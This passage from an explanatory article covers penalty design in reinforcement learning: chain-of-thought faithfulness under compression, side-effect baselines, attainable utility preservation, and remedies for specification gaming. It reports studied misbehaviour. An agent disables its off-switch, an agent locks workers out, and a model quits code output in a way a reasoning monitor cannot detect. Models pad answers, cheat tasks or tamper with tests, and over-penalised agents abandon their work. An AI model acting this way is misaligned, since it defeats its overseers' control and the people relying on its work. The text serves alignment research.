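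Most of the disagreement comes from how faithfulness is defined. Arora and Zanette searched for words such as "professor". The post used a language model to judge whether the reasoning presented the tip as a ground for the answer, so a model that mentioned the professor and then claimed to think for itself counted as unfaithful. By this stricter measure, even Arora and Zanette's models became more faithful as the penalty rose. The post largely reproduced their result when it used their measure. Shorter answers explain at most part of the increase in faithfulness, and the researchers found no convincing explanation for it. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

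The same post also reports less reassuring results. In a programming task, its most compressed model made the necessary change but often stopped before copying out the rest of the code, and a language model that read the reasoning couldn't detect the decision to stop. When later parts of the code also needed changes, the model included them. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, all three models tested gave more curt refusals and fewer with an explanation. There was little difference on 100 ordinary chat requests. The evidence on readability is therefore partial and doesn't support a general claim that shorter reasoning is less honest.

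### Charging for side effects

If an agent can reach its goal by causing damage that nobody thought to penalise, a designer could penalise any change beyond what the task needs. This requires a baseline state that counts as no change, and a way to measure how far the world is from it.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) points out that using the starting state, the obvious baseline, can penalise the agent for changes it didn't cause. If mechanics use oil from the workshop's tank, the depot agent incurs a penalty as the level falls, so it gains by locking them out.

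Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted avoids this fault but creates another. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so it counts as a side effect for as long as it stays intact. The agent does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and then breaking the vase. The paper addresses this with the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it intact, so breaking it incurs a penalty.

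| What happens | Starting state | Never acted | Doing nothing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics use oil | Agent pays, so it gains by stopping them | No charge | No charge |
| Agent breaks the vase it rescued | Agent pays | Agent stops paying | Agent pays |
| Agent opens a slow leak and then waits | Agent pays as the oil escapes | Agent pays as the oil escapes | No charge while it waits |

The last row shows a weakness of the stepwise baseline. The penalty for opening the valve has to include the leak's predicted later effects, or the agent is never penalised for them. Any baseline of inaction also assumes that doing nothing is safe. If the agent is driving the van at speed, doing nothing means letting go of the wheel, so the baseline is a crash and steering round a bend counts as a large change to the world.

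There are two main ways to measure the distance. Relative reachability, from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), asks which states the agent can no longer reach as easily:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\max\big(0,\ R(b,x) - R(s,x)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of states, $R(s,x)$ measures how easily the agent can get from the current state $s$ to state $x$, and $R(b,x)$ measures how easily it can get there from the baseline state $b$. Breaking a vase makes every state with a whole vase unreachable, while moving a box that the agent can push back reduces reachability only a little.

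Attainable utility preservation looks at goals instead of states. The designer lists some auxiliary goals, and the agent pays for changing how well it could achieve them. In the form that *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives, with one common choice of scale, the reward is

$$r = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

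where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best return the agent could still get on goal $i$ after action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Suppose the two auxiliary goals are to keep the tank full and to get the van to town. Doing nothing leaves attainable returns of 10 and 5, while pouring oil from the tank into the van leaves 4 and 9. The changes are 6 and 4, so the penalty is 10/15, or 0.67 times λ.

This formula penalises gains as well as losses. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such methods, notes that this discourages an agent from gathering power. In the 2018 paper's off-switch test with the never-acted baseline, agents penalised only for lost options disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any difference did not. An agent that never acts gets switched off and can reach very little afterwards, so disabling the switch only adds options. However, the formula also penalises useful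 gains, such as repairing a van that everyone needs.

Both measures were among the best performers across the 2018 paper's test environments when used with the stepwise baseline, but they still depend on the size of the penalty. Doing nothing always has zero penalty under that baseline, so a high enough λ makes inaction the best plan, and the SafeLife agents stopped doing their tasks as their penalty rose. Agents can also go back to substituting unpenalised actions for penalised ones, because a change that affects none of the auxiliary goals has no penalty.

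### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to price the substitute. If the designer detects the unwanted route with probability $q$ and then subtracts a fine $F$, the priced route is better when

$$F > \frac{V_u - V_p + c}{q}$$

For the depot, the designer can simply subtract the courier's bill from the agent's reward. Cheating is harder to penalise correctly because some of it goes unnoticed. Suppose one hint guarantees a win and carries a penalty of 7, so that winning with the hint earns 3, while cheating earns 10 before any fine. If the designer catches half of all cheating, the fine has to exceed 14. With a hint penalty of 2, it would only have to exceed 4. Lowering the hint penalty therefore reduces the need for detection, but the agent will use more hints. A fine also does not penalise forms of cheating that go undetected, so training may teach the agent to use those.

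Designers can penalise one action to shift an agent's effort towards another. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, used a reward model that favoured long responses, and their language model learned to pad its answers instead of reasoning. They added a penalty that applies when the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the reasoning. The model could then give a long answer without penalty by reasoning more.

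Another option is to exempt required checks from the charge, for example by giving the agent one free confirmation before each irreversible step or a free allowance of tokens for a final check. The free check is itself unpriced, so a model could move its ordinary reasoning into it, and the allowance needs a limit. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) keeps the charge, has the agent compare it with how much an answer is likely to improve the result, and caps the number of questions. This works only as well as the agent's estimates, which have to include harm that the task reward ignores. For a check that must always happen, a penalty for skipping it is simpler, but the program needs a record of when the check was due.

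Finally, the designer can forbid the unwanted route. Roth and colleagues found that an explicit ban reduced cheating in all five models but did not end it. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight settings where they could get a high score by unintended means, including a sales assistant short of its quota and a programming task with a faulty test. Bans again substantially reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. Letting the model withdraw from a task it couldn't complete honestly had a similar effect. This gives the model an easy alternative to cheating, but may also lead it to abandon tasks it could have finished.

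A technical block, such as removing the agent's permission to change the files that record its score, is stronger. But the designer has to anticipate the action to be blocked, and the block may remove access the agent needs for honest work. For example, if an agent can't open the test files, it can't tamper with them or report that one of the tests is wrong.
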